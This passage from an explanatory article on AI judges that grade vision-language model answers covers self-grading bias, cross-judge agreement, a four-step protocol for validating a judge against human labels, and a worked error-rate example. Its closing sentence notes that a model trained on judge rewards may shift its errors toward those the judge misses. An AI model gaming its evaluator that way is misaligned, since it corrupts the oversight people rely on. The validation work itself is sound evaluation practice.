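Guo and colleagues also used Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge for their main results, so it was grading its own answers. This doesn't seem to have inflated the gain on the third measure, which was 12.6 points with this judge, below the median of 15.0 with judges from other companies. Overall, it was slightly more lenient than the other eleven judges, passing 50.9 percent of checklist items, compared with 50.0 percent for the next most lenient.

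*Humanity's Sixth Sense* also re-graded five models with judges from three companies, and the resulting scores had correlations of at least 0.98. Judges with a good reference have less room to disagree than the two in Bhatnagar's study, because those judges had to check the images themselves. But judges that share a reference can all repeat a mistake in it or accept the same invented detail. Guo and colleagues didn't compare any of their judges with human labels, so their test shows how far the conclusions depend on the choice of judge, not whether the judges were right.

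### Checking a judge before relying on it

Someone about to rely on a judge can test it on a few hundred of their own items:

1. Hide the image, the query and the response in turn. Try a blank and a replacement from a similar item for each. Record how many verdicts change as well as any change in accuracy, because corrected and spoiled verdicts can cancel out.
2. Insert one visual error into each of about 100 correct answers, and leave the images unedited. Use answers from every model in the comparison, and calculate the miss rates separately. Include harmless rewordings as a control, and count ties separately from correct choices.
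3. Let the judge decline to give a verdict when an input is missing or doesn't fit. Count its refusals, and check that it doesn't also decline many ordinary items.
4. Have people who can see the image label a random sample of the judge's verdicts, without knowing what the judge decided. Include answers it accepted as well as ones it rejected, from each model.

The fourth step would expose the wrong ranking in the invented example. Among 100 accepted answers from each model, people would find about 13 errors for Model X and 3 for Model Y. Adding the errors the judge missed to those it found gives an estimate of each model's true error rate:

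Model X: 8% + 0.92 × 13% = 20%

Model Y: 9.6% + 0.904 × 2.7% = 12%

With samples of 100, the difference between the two models' error rates among accepted answers would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so comparing models with closer error rates would require more labels. If the judge selects outputs, people should label the selected ones, since these can contain more missed errors than a random sample. If it supplies training rewards, people should label new samples during training, because the model's errors may shift towards those the judge misses.
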